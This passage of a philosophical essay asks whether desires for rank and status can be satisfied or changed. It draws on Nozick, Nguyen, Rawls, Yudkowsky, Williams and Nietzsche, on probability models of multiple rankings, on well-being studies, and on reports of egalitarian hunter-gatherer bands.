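Kohn also argues that people could have the same fun without opponents. In ordinary musical chairs, one child is left out each round. The psychologist Terry Orlick kept removing chairs but asked the children to fit everyone onto those that remained, until they were all squeezing onto one. After he taught a group of children games without opponents, all the girls and two-thirds of the boys preferred them. Much of what people enjoy in games may therefore not depend on beating anyone. But a shrinking number of chairs can't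 adapt to what Irene does, as an opponent like Hugo can.

### When winning matters after the game

Nguyen says an aim is disposable only if it isn't tied to a person's lasting interests, and prizes can create that tie. Suppose Irene and Hugo both teach chess, and parents want lessons from the club champion. If Hugo loses the final, he may lose his students, so the result still matters to him after the game. He has the same sort of reason to want to win as Ines has to want to be richer than Omar. Ryan and Reeve (2021), in *Intrinsic Motivation, Psychological Needs, and Competition*, say that contests can make an activity more enjoyable through well-matched challenges and quick feedback, but less enjoyable through pressure and negative feedback.

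Ranking tables can help striving players find opponents of similar strength, but they also give players a number to show off. A club could use unpublished ratings to arrange matches. Players who want only a close game would lose nothing, but those who want others to see their ratings would.

Marta wants to be first for its own sake, so she would be pleased if the database took 3,000 citations away from Paul. She could instead treat her pursuit of him as a game, taking up the aim of passing him because it makes her work more exciting and dropping it when she retires. In that case the loss of his citations wouldn't please her, because it would end the chase. Her situation also differs from a game because Paul never agreed to play, and other people need her results to be accurate whether or not she is winning.

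Nguyen accepts that some athletes want what Marta wants, and that for them a contest is zero-sum. He denies that they play better than striving players do, in the sense of having a better way to play, but he doesn't show that they are mistaken. Even in Suits's utopia, a championship among people who valued only the title would disappoint everyone but the winner.

An adviser who knew everything about Irene's future might want her to care more about the struggle than the title. As she gets older, her chance of beating the club's best players might fall to 0.1, and a championship final would then be worth only 1 to her if she cared only about winning. If she cared about the struggle, she could play opponents of her own strength and keep getting 5. But Irene may know all this and still prefer one title to forty years of close games. If Hugo feels the same way about the only final they will ever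 reach, one of them won't get the title they both want.

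## Can many separate rankings give everyone a high place?

Several philosophers have hoped that a society with many rankings could give nearly everyone a high place in one that matters to them, even though the number of high places in any single ranking is fixed. For example, Hugo may lose the only chess final he ever reaches but still be the best cook in the club. If he cares more about cooking, he may not mind the loss much.

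### Weighing things differently

Nozick thought that people can judge how well they do something only by comparing themselves with others. In *Equality, Envy, Exploitation, Etc*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 of every 150 jump shots with a basketball. His neighbors sink one in 150, so he and they think he is very good. After the professional star Jerry West arrives, the man no longer thinks he is any good, although he shoots as well as before.

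In Nozick's model, people vary along many "dimensions". Each person gives every status dimension a weight, judges how she does on it against the people she compares herself with, and forms an overall opinion of herself. If everyone gives the same dimension a heavy weight, people who score low on it may come to feel inferior as persons. If people weight the dimensions differently, everyone could be near the top by her own weighting.

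Suppose Irene is better at chess and Hugo is better at cooking. Each gets 1 for being ahead in a skill and −1 for being behind, multiplied by that skill's weight.

| Weights | Irene | Hugo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give chess 0.8 and cooking 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Each gives 0.8 to the skill they are better at | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Each gives 0.8 to the skill they are worse at | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

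Extra rankings can raise total satisfaction, but only if people care most about the rankings in which they do well. Some people argue that status in a small field must be zero-sum, since the best goalkeeper in a village league keeps every other goalkeeper out of that place, and the sum of many zero-sum contests is still zero. This is true of the places, but the total satisfaction people get from them can vary, as in Ana and Ben's contest to lead their party.

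People do seem to place a high value on the things they do well, and Freiman cites work by Abraham Tesser and Delroy Paulhus (1983) as evidence of this tendency. This may be partly because people practice what they already value. But if Hugo values cooking only because he wins at it, he might be embarrassed to find this out. He would then have to decide whether he would still care about cooking if Irene were better at that too.

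### How many rankings would it take?

Suppose that a person's place in one ranking reveals nothing about her place in another. Her chance of missing the top tenth of any one ranking is 0.9, so her chance of missing it in all of k rankings is 0.9^k. Her chance of being in the top tenth of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.9^k,

which is about 65 percent for 10 rankings and 90 percent for 22.

First place is much scarcer than a high place. If each ranking has one winner, k rankings have at most k different winners, so n people can all be first in something only if there are at least n rankings. Even with n rankings, some people would probably win several and others none. If chance decided every place, the probability of a person being first in at least one ranking would be 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k, or about 63 percent when k equals n and n is large.

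| Number of rankings | In the top tenth of at least one | First of 50 people in at least one | First of 1,000 people in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 1% |
| 22 | 90% | 36% | 2% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 5% |

These figures are reassuring only for people who judge themselves by what they do best. Nozick points out that others feel worthless if they do badly on any important dimension. By the same formula, a person has a 65 percent chance of being in the bottom tenth of at least one of ten rankings, so adding rankings would make these people feel worse.

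### Smaller circles

The table also shows that dividing people into smaller groups creates more first places. In his post *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky argues that modern communities are too large for minds like ours. The title refers to Robin Dunbar, who calculated from primate brain and group sizes that human groups naturally have about 150 members. Yudkowsky calls a literal reading of that number more or less bogus and notes that close-knit hunter-gatherer bands typically have 30 to 50 members. He argues that in a band of that size it would be easier to find something important to be the best at. In a world of billions, people compare themselves with the richest and most attractive people alive, whom they will almost certainly never meet.

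Yudkowsky also noted that people can invent small fields. He contrasts being the best at Go, which many people know and play, with being the best at "playing tennis using a football". He calls a specialization natural if it would arise without an oversupply of people trying to enter the field. Isaac Newton could specialize in physics, while a physicist today has to choose a branch because nobody could master all of it. But some narrower specialties exist only because a thousand rivals are desperate to differ from one another.

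Suppose a title is worth having only if at least m people care about the contest, and each person can care about at most c contests. Then n people can support at most nc/m contests, so at most a fraction c/m of them can be first in one. If a contest needs 50 people who care and each person has room for ten contests, at most one person in five can hold a title. Adding people doesn't raise this limit. Everyone can be first in something only if c is at least as large as m. Yudkowsky hopes that future people will be able to keep track of many more relationships and fields than we can, which would raise c.

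Rawls thinks it is normally enough for each person to belong to at least one association whose other members appreciate what she does, even if she ranks first in none. The absolute level of achievement doesn't matter, so the members of a village choir can value one another's singing even if none of them would pass an audition for an opera house. A person who has no ear for music and doesn't try to be a musician has no reason to feel ashamed, because shame depends on what people are trying to do. Rawls expects the many associations in a just society to divide it into "noncomparing groups", so that the choir and the chess club don't measure themselves against each other.

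Rawls is describing appreciation, which all forty members of a choir can have, while Yudkowsky is describing being the best. Freiman shifts between these two ideas. He says that philosophers seek status by publishing in good journals, lawyers by winning cases, and others through softball leagues or pub trivia tournaments, and that each group pays little attention to the others' measures. He also thinks rivalry is mostly local. A student whose roommate gets into the medical school that rejected her will mind that acceptance more than those of hundreds of strangers.

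### Does local standing make people happier?

*The Local-Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus, Galinsky and Keltner, 2012) reports, from four studies, that respect and admiration in face-to-face groups, such as friends or coworkers, had a stronger effect on well-being than socioeconomic status did. An earlier version, *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and Keltner, 2011), attributed this to feelings of power and social acceptance. Everyone in a group can feel accepted, so part of the benefit may not depend on rank.

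One of the four studies did not replicate. In that experiment, mentioned earlier, people imagined meeting someone of very high or very low standing. When many laboratories repeated it, the people who were supposed to feel high in standing reported slightly lower well-being than the others.

Anderson and Hildreth (2024), in *Status and subjective well-being*, instead assigned students to groups of five and gave them false reports of how much status the group had awarded each member, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each student was told that she had received a 4 or a 6, and that her teammates had typically received a 4 or a 6. The first experiment had 226 students. The second had 405, about half of whom first wrote about their most important values, while the rest wrote about why values they cared little about might matter to someone else. The table shows average well-being, where zero is roughly the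 average for all participants.

| Own rating | Teammates' rating | First experiment | Second, after writing about unimportant values | Second, after writing about important values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.39 |

Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the desire for status is competitive, since students felt better when their teammates stood lower. But most of that difference comes from the students in the bottom row, who were the only ones in their groups with a low rating. Students who were the only ones with a high rating felt clearly better than those who shared it in the first experiment, but not in the second. And unless students had written about their important values, a group in which everyone got a 6 was not clearly happier than one in which everyone got a 4. So these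 students seem to have minded being behind more than they enjoyed being ahead. If that is typical, most people need a circle in which they aren't at the bottom, which is much easier to arrange than first place for everyone.

In the last column, students who had written about their own values were happier when everybody had a high rating than students who had written about unimportant ones. But they felt just as bad as the others when they alone had a low rating. This is only a hint that people who think about what matters to them find it easier to share esteem, because the second experiment had only about 50 students in each cell and writing about values did not reliably change the effects of standing overall.

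An earlier study by Tyler and Blader, which Anderson and Hildreth discuss, found that people's self-esteem depended on whether the members of their group respected them and hardly at all on whether they ranked above the others. This finding fits Rawls's example of the choir better than Yudkowsky's example of the band.

### Rankings that don't stay separate

The 65 percent figure depends on the rankings being independent, and real ones aren't. A girl with good health, patient teachers and parents who can pay for lessons is likely to be better than average at chess, tennis and the violin. If scores follow bell curves and any two rankings have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of being in the top tenth of at least one of ten rankings falls from 65 percent to about 40 percent. With 22 rankings, it falls from 90 percent to about 53 percent.

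Some people would rank near the bottom in everything. Nozick asks how we might encourage such a person. We could tell her that she has done a great deal with the abilities she had, but this only ranks her on another dimension, how much of her potential she has fulfilled.

People also rank the rankings, so Hugo may be the club's best cook and know that everyone there admires chess players more. When people can't see who has the quality they value most, they may judge by something they can see. Nozick's example is a society that values divine grace above everything else and comes to treat worldly success as a sign of it. Money can easily become such a sign, because it is simple to count and brings advantages in many fields. Freiman himself says that people need a certain level of wealth to take part in many of the associations he describes.

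In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer proposes keeping the spheres of life separate, so that success in one doesn't bring advantages in another. A rich man could buy a yacht, but not a seat in parliament, a literary prize or a better place in the queue for an operation. This would stop him from buying a higher place in other rankings, but his neighbors might still admire him more than a prizewinning writer.

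Another remedy is to make wealth equal. Freiman objects that this would leave people with one fewer ranking in which to excel. He quotes Walzer, who said that if we gave out the goods that win public recognition in equal parts, they would "instantly cease (because of the equality) to command admiration". Nozick also expected the remaining differences to hurt more. In the simple model, though, going from ten rankings to nine only lowers the chance of a place in some top tenth from 65 to 61 percent. If money was the reason the other rankings were correlated, making it equal could raise the chance, from about 40 percent with ten rankings correlated at 0.5 to 61 percent with nine independent ones.

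Nozick doubted that a government could bring about different weights by campaigning against the common ones. The more people supported the campaign, the more they would judge one another by their contributions to it.

### Would local pride survive full information?

The villager's pride in his basketball lasted only until Jerry West arrived. Idealized reflection would show him how he compares with every player in the world, which could destroy the comfort of ranking high in a small group. Whether it would depends on what he was proud of. If he wanted to be a great shooter, he would learn that he isn't one, but if he wanted to be the player his neighbors rely on, nothing he learned would change whether he is.

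Full information might also make distant celebrities matter less. According to *Dunbar's Function*, the media report on the very rich and the very beautiful as if they made up a large part of the world, and people find it hard to adjust for how rare they are. A person who vividly understood that there is one Jerry West among millions of basketball players might go back to comparing himself with his neighbors.

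Successful people may find this harder. A reader of Yudkowsky's post remarked that academics overspecialize to find a small pond, while the superstars among them see the world as other high achievers and "assorted debris". Students who move among stronger rivals can lose their sense of standing, which psychologists call the big-fish-little-pond effect. Nozick thought that a student admitted to a prestigious college is proudest of it in her last months of high school, before everyone around her has been admitted too. Yet most such students still go, presumably because they want what the college offers.

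Nozick suggests that the most important things may not lend themselves to ranking. He quotes Timothy Leary, the psychologist and advocate of psychedelic drugs, as wanting to be the holiest and wisest man alive. Nozick finds this ambition bizarre, although there is nothing odd about wanting to be as wise as one can. If he is right about ranking, a person who came to care mainly about the most important things after reflection wouldn't need a ranking of her own.

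### What rivals could agree on

Many separate rankings can satisfy people's desires for rank at the same time, but only if people will accept a high place in one of them. Marta could be the most cited chemist who studies clay, and Paul the most cited who studies peat. If each wants only to be first in a field that they and some colleagues take seriously, both can have what they want.

According to Freiman, the soprano Maria Callas demanded that any opera house where she sang pay her one dollar more than its next-highest-paid singer. If a tenor made the same demand, the house couldn't satisfy them both. Ranking sopranos and tenors separately would solve the problem only if the two singers stopped comparing their fees with each other. Likewise, being first in clay wouldn't fully satisfy Marta as long as she wants to outrank every soil chemist, including Paul.

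People who accept local standing could all want a world with many rankings, and their wishes would not conflict. But people who stand high in a ranking that nearly everyone cares about have a reason to oppose such a world. For example, a man whom the whole town admires for his fortune would lose most of his admirers if his neighbors came to care about chess or choirs instead.

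## Would people without desires for rank still be themselves?

A society with many rankings gives more people a high place, but it doesn't change how much they want one. Someone might prefer to change the desire instead. Judit is 24 and plays second violin in a city orchestra. She wants to play better than everyone she studied with, above all Anton, who already leads the orchestra. She wants this for its own sake and isn't ashamed of it.

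If Judit could stop wanting rank, she would still have the same body, memories and debts, so in one sense she would be the same person. The worry is about her character, because she may feel today that a woman who didn't care about Anton would be a stranger to her.

### What would go with the desire

Judit would keep some of her ambition. She also wants to play Bach's Chaconne, a long and difficult piece for solo violin, without a weak bar, and she could want that even if there were nobody to outdo.

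Similarly, only some of her pride and shame is about rank. She is proud of having beaten Anton in a competition when she was 19 and of a slow movement that brought her teacher to tears, but only the first is pride in rank. If she forgot her notes in a solo, she would be ashamed even if nobody else had played.

Honor is more mixed, since only some forms of it depend on rank. A gentleman who fought a duel over an insult was defending his rank above most other men. A violinist who tells an audition jury that one of its members is her cousin also acts from a sense of honor, but every other violinist could have just as much of it.

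Judit would find it hardest to do without the habit of comparing her work with other people's. She knows a passage is difficult because she has heard good players miss it, and she noticed her own careless tuning only after sitting behind Anton. She could still learn from listening to him without caring which of them was better. But people compare more carefully when they care about the result, so she might stop comparing if she no longer wanted to rank higher.

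### Three ways to change her

Someone could delete Judit's desire, weaken it, or turn it toward a standard of playing. A simple model shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose each daily hour of practice is worth *a* to her because of the music it will let her play, and *r* because it gets her ahead of others. Practicing *h* hours costs her h²/2 in tiredness and lost time, so one more hour costs about *h*. She will practice until

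h = a + r.

Let a be 3 and r be 2, so that she now practices five hours a day.

| Change | a | r | Hours of practice | When Anton plays better than she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 5 | She is miserable |
| Deleted | 3 | 0 | 3 | She enjoys the concert |
| Weakened | 3 | 1 | 4 | She minds for an evening |
| Turned toward a standard | 5 | 0 | 5 | She listens for what she can't yet do |

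If Judit had only ever cared about winning, a would be 0, and removing the desire would end her career. If r were only 0.2, hardly anyone would notice the change.

The last row resembles what Emile's tutor does when he compares the boy's jumps only with his jumps from the year before. This works only if she can describe the standard without referring to other players, as in "every voice in the fugue should be audible." If her standard is "better than anyone has played it," she again has a desire for rank.

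### Projects that give a life its point

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason to think that deleting a desire could distort a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work asks how moral theories can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. In "Persons, Character and Morality" he distinguished "categorical" desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, from desires she has only on the assumption that she will go on living. Judit's desire for a warm flat is of the latter kind, since she would rather not be cold as long as she is alive. Her desire to master the Chaconne may be categorical.

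*The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains Williams's idea of a "ground project", which is bound up with a person's existence, gives her life meaning, and drives her on into the future. Such a project may conflict radically with morality, but it doesn't have to be selfish and may even require her to sacrifice herself.

If surpassing Anton is Judit's ground project, deleting that desire might leave her with no reason to practice or to do much else, and telling her that she would be calmer wouldn't answer her objection. But Williams thought that most people have a network of projects and that life would lose its meaning only if they lost most of them. Judit also has the music, her sister and a half-finished plan to teach in her home town.

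His argument therefore gives a strong reason not to remove the desire from someone who lives for little else, but a weak one for most other people. It is a reason for the person who has the desire, and other people needn't always defer to it. For example, a dictator might see no point in his life apart from ruling, but his subjects could still want him to lose that desire.

### Rivalry as a source of culture

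In his early essay "Homer's Contest," Nietzsche defended rivalry for what it had given the Greeks. He drew on the poet Hesiod, who described two goddesses of strife. One drives people to war. The other makes an idle man plow and plant when he sees his neighbor's wealth, and sets potter against potter and singer against singer. Hesiod thought the second was good for people. According to Hermitary's *Nietzsche on Homer*, Nietzsche thought the Greeks pursued contests deliberately, because the resulting envy and rivalry kept people striving to do their best.

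He also thought that achievement spread this way. "Every great Hellene passes on the torch of the contest," he wrote (trans. Acampora 2003). Wilson (2005), in *Nietzsche's Early Political Thinking*, argues that the essay's central point is a contest among geniuses across the ages. In that kind of contest, Judit could surpass Jascha Heifetz without disappointing him, since he died in 1987.

Nietzsche gives the example of the Ephesians, who banished the philosopher Hermodorus out of envy. Plutarch also attributed ostracism, the Athenian practice of exiling people by vote, to envy, but Nietzsche thought it originally protected the contest, since others would stop trying if one man were too far ahead. So his ideal culture needs many people who want to be first, and it also needs to stop any of them from staying first unchallenged. Judit's ambition would be useful to it only while someone could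 still beat her.

If Nietzsche is right, audiences would lose something if every violinist stopped caring who was best. The studies of rivals described earlier give him some support. But this is a reason for audiences to want Judit to keep her desire. If the desire made her wretched, she could reply that she had no obligation to suffer for them. Musicians might also adopt the aim of winning only during a competition, as Nguyen's players do, though Nietzsche would probably have found that too tame.

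### Desires that people are glad to lose

A person can have a strong, long-standing desire that is present in nearly everything they do and still not want to keep it as part of who they are. A man who has smoked for thirty years may reach for a cigarette with every cup of coffee and find it hard to imagine himself without one. But if he manages to quit, he is unlikely to complain that doing so destroyed his personality.

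Many religious traditions have treated vanity in the same way. Under the sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, an abbot must take a monk away from his craft if he becomes conceited about his skill, and may let him return only after he has humbled himself. The monks thought this would help him become the person he had come to the monastery to be, rather than turn him into somebody else.

The comparison to addiction fits some musicians better than others. Judit's colleague Viktor can't enjoy a concert because he keeps counting the other violinists' mistakes, and he hates this in himself. He is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and Yudkowsky's clause about being the people we wished we were would exclude his desire. Judit likes her ambition, which gets her out of bed to practice, whereas an addiction usually crowds out the other things a person cares about.

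The smoker asked for treatment and the monk chose the monastery, so these examples support removing the desire from people who want to be rid of it, but not from Judit. The methods may also fail. The experiments with yoga students suggested that people who practice humility can become proud of it.

### Would she accept the steps?

Judit could become indifferent to Anton's success in two ways. In the first, she spends ten years playing string quartets with him, finds that he is frightened before every concert, and gradually cares more about the quartet than about which of them is better. In the second, her sister secretly puts a drug in her coffee, and the next morning she doesn't care. She might end up with exactly the same desires in both cases, but most people would say that she grew in the first and that somebody tampered with her in the second.

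The difference between them is whether the earlier Judit would have accepted the steps if she had understood them. This seems a better test than how much she changes. A woman of 60 may have almost nothing in common with the girl she was at 15 and still see her life as her own. Even a small change can be a serious wrong if somebody forces it on her.

Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person must be able to motivate her, and the test also helps an account of her good meet this requirement. Norlin's chocolate hater has no reason to care what a chocolate-loving version of herself would order. The ambitious Judit might feel the same way if someone simply described her indifferent self to her. But she can see the appeal of playing quartets with good musicians, and once she has done that, she may see the appeal of the next step. These steps connect her present motives to later ones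 that she can't yet share.

It is unclear which version of Judit must accept the changes. Suppose her desire to surpass Anton has a strength of 10, and she would always agree to reduce it by up to 2, but no more. Five reductions would eliminate the desire, and Judit would agree to each one at the time. But the original Judit would have refused to go below 8. If each later self's consent is enough, a series of small steps could lead her to any desires at all. If the original Judit must approve the final result, she could never learn anything that would surprise her.

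It makes more sense to ask Judit which ways of changing her desire she would accept. Students who enroll in a philosophy course don't know what they will believe at the end of it, but they accept having their minds changed by arguments and would not accept hypnosis. Judit could likewise accept experience, honest criticism and time to think, wherever these led, and refuse drugs and flattery. This would allow her desire to weaken or to become a desire to play to a certain standard, but it would rule out deleting the desire against her will, however good the result.

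A second problem is that a person's desire for rank may itself be the reason they refuse to give it up. Judit might refuse to give up any ambition because she expects Anton to keep his and pull further ahead. We could ask her whether she would agree if Anton gave up the same amount. If she says yes, she objects to losing ground, and an agreement between them would meet her objection, as it would for Lena and Tom. If she still says no, she values the ambition itself, and under the test she keeps it.

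### Bands that hold down would-be leaders

Anthropologists have described societies that discourage people from trying to rise above others. Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, calls people who try to dominate their band "upstarts" and collects reports of how nomadic hunter-gatherers deal with them. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, a man who has killed a large animal is supposed to say that he saw nothing, or perhaps something tiny. The people who help him carry it home complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a boastful hunter might one day kill somebody, and that by belittling his meat "we cool his heart and make him gentle".

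If mockery fails, a band may disobey the upstart, stop talking to him, move away without him or expel him. The Netsilik of Arctic Canada once executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them.

Boehm thinks people in these bands still have tendencies to dominate, and the others keep them from acting on these. His most detailed case is Inuttiaq, the religious leader of a tiny band of Utku, an Inuit people of northern Canada. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived in his household. Inuttiaq never lost his temper with people, but he beat his dogs with unusual fury and had fantasies full of stabbings and murders. When he tried to make the congregation stand during services, more and more people ignored him. He was careful not to press the point and eventually gave up, and the band went on respecting him.

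Inuttiaq's desire to direct others was obvious, but he was unusual, so we can't learn much about his neighbors from him. They may also have wanted to give orders and hidden it better, or they may have had little wish to. Boehm notes that several hundred studies of foragers contain only a few detailed descriptions of a political crisis over an upstart. We would expect so few descriptions if few people wanted power, but also if the sanctions worked.

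Robert Kelly, another specialist on foragers, argued that inequality comes from people's efforts to do well in evolutionary competition, and denied that they have an inborn tendency to dominate. Boehm replies that people who live together often compete face to face, so selection would have preserved tendencies to threaten and to submit. People raised where rank brings little might not want it much if Kelly is right, but if Boehm is right, they would need restraining in every generation.

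### Was the desire absent or only checked?

Recent research mostly suggests that the desire for rank was held in check. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, analyzed 666 paragraphs about four African hunter-gatherer groups and found that all four worked to stay equal, but in different ways. The Mbuti of the Congo rainforest and the San, who include the !Kung, relied heavily on ridicule and disapproval, while the Hadza of Tanzania relied more on moving away from anyone overbearing. These groups are among the most equal societies known to anthropologists. The same researchers' first search, which covered foragers around the world, found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality.

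Cases of nomads settling are especially informative. Thomson and colleagues mention that settled !Kung developed central leaders and differences in wealth, and that competition for leadership increased among the Lanoh of Malaysia after they moved into larger communities. If adults who had lived as equals soon began to compete, they probably had the desire all along, but if competition took a generation to develop, their children may have learned the desire.

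Some critics doubt that the bands were so equal. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find inequality in seven areas in supposedly egalitarian societies, including leadership, reproduction and relations between men and women. They think people there keep things fairly equal largely out of self-interest, which includes concern for their own status. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that even among the Hadza, men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives.

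In an experiment with the Hadza, participants could give food to a partner or take it. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) reports that only 40.9 percent of those who started with more shared any, while 58.8 percent of those who started with less took from their partner, often more than they needed to make the shares equal. Taking everything was the most common choice overall. This shows that Hadza equality doesn't depend on people preferring equal shares, but it doesn't show that they want rank, since someone who takes all the food may just want the food.

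Equality doesn't require anyone to lose the desire to dominate. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) presents a mathematical model of selfish individuals who all want to dominate and all resent being dominated. As their ability to gossip improves, they form coalitions against whoever is on top, until the whole group suddenly shares the top position. The model assumes that the desire stays the same, so it can't show whether it does in real bands.

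The bands are therefore weak evidence of what people without desires for rank would be like. But they show that people can live full lives, with jokes, friendships and respect for good hunters, while seldom acting on such desires. Judit's orchestra could likewise forbid her to humiliate weaker players without trying to change her ambition.

But holding back a desire is hard on the person who has it. Boehm reports that the Arapaho of North America expected their chiefs to be forceful with white people and humble at home, and that the chiefs hated having to be so unassuming. A chief who had to hide his desire for rank every day might have welcomed a way to want rank less.
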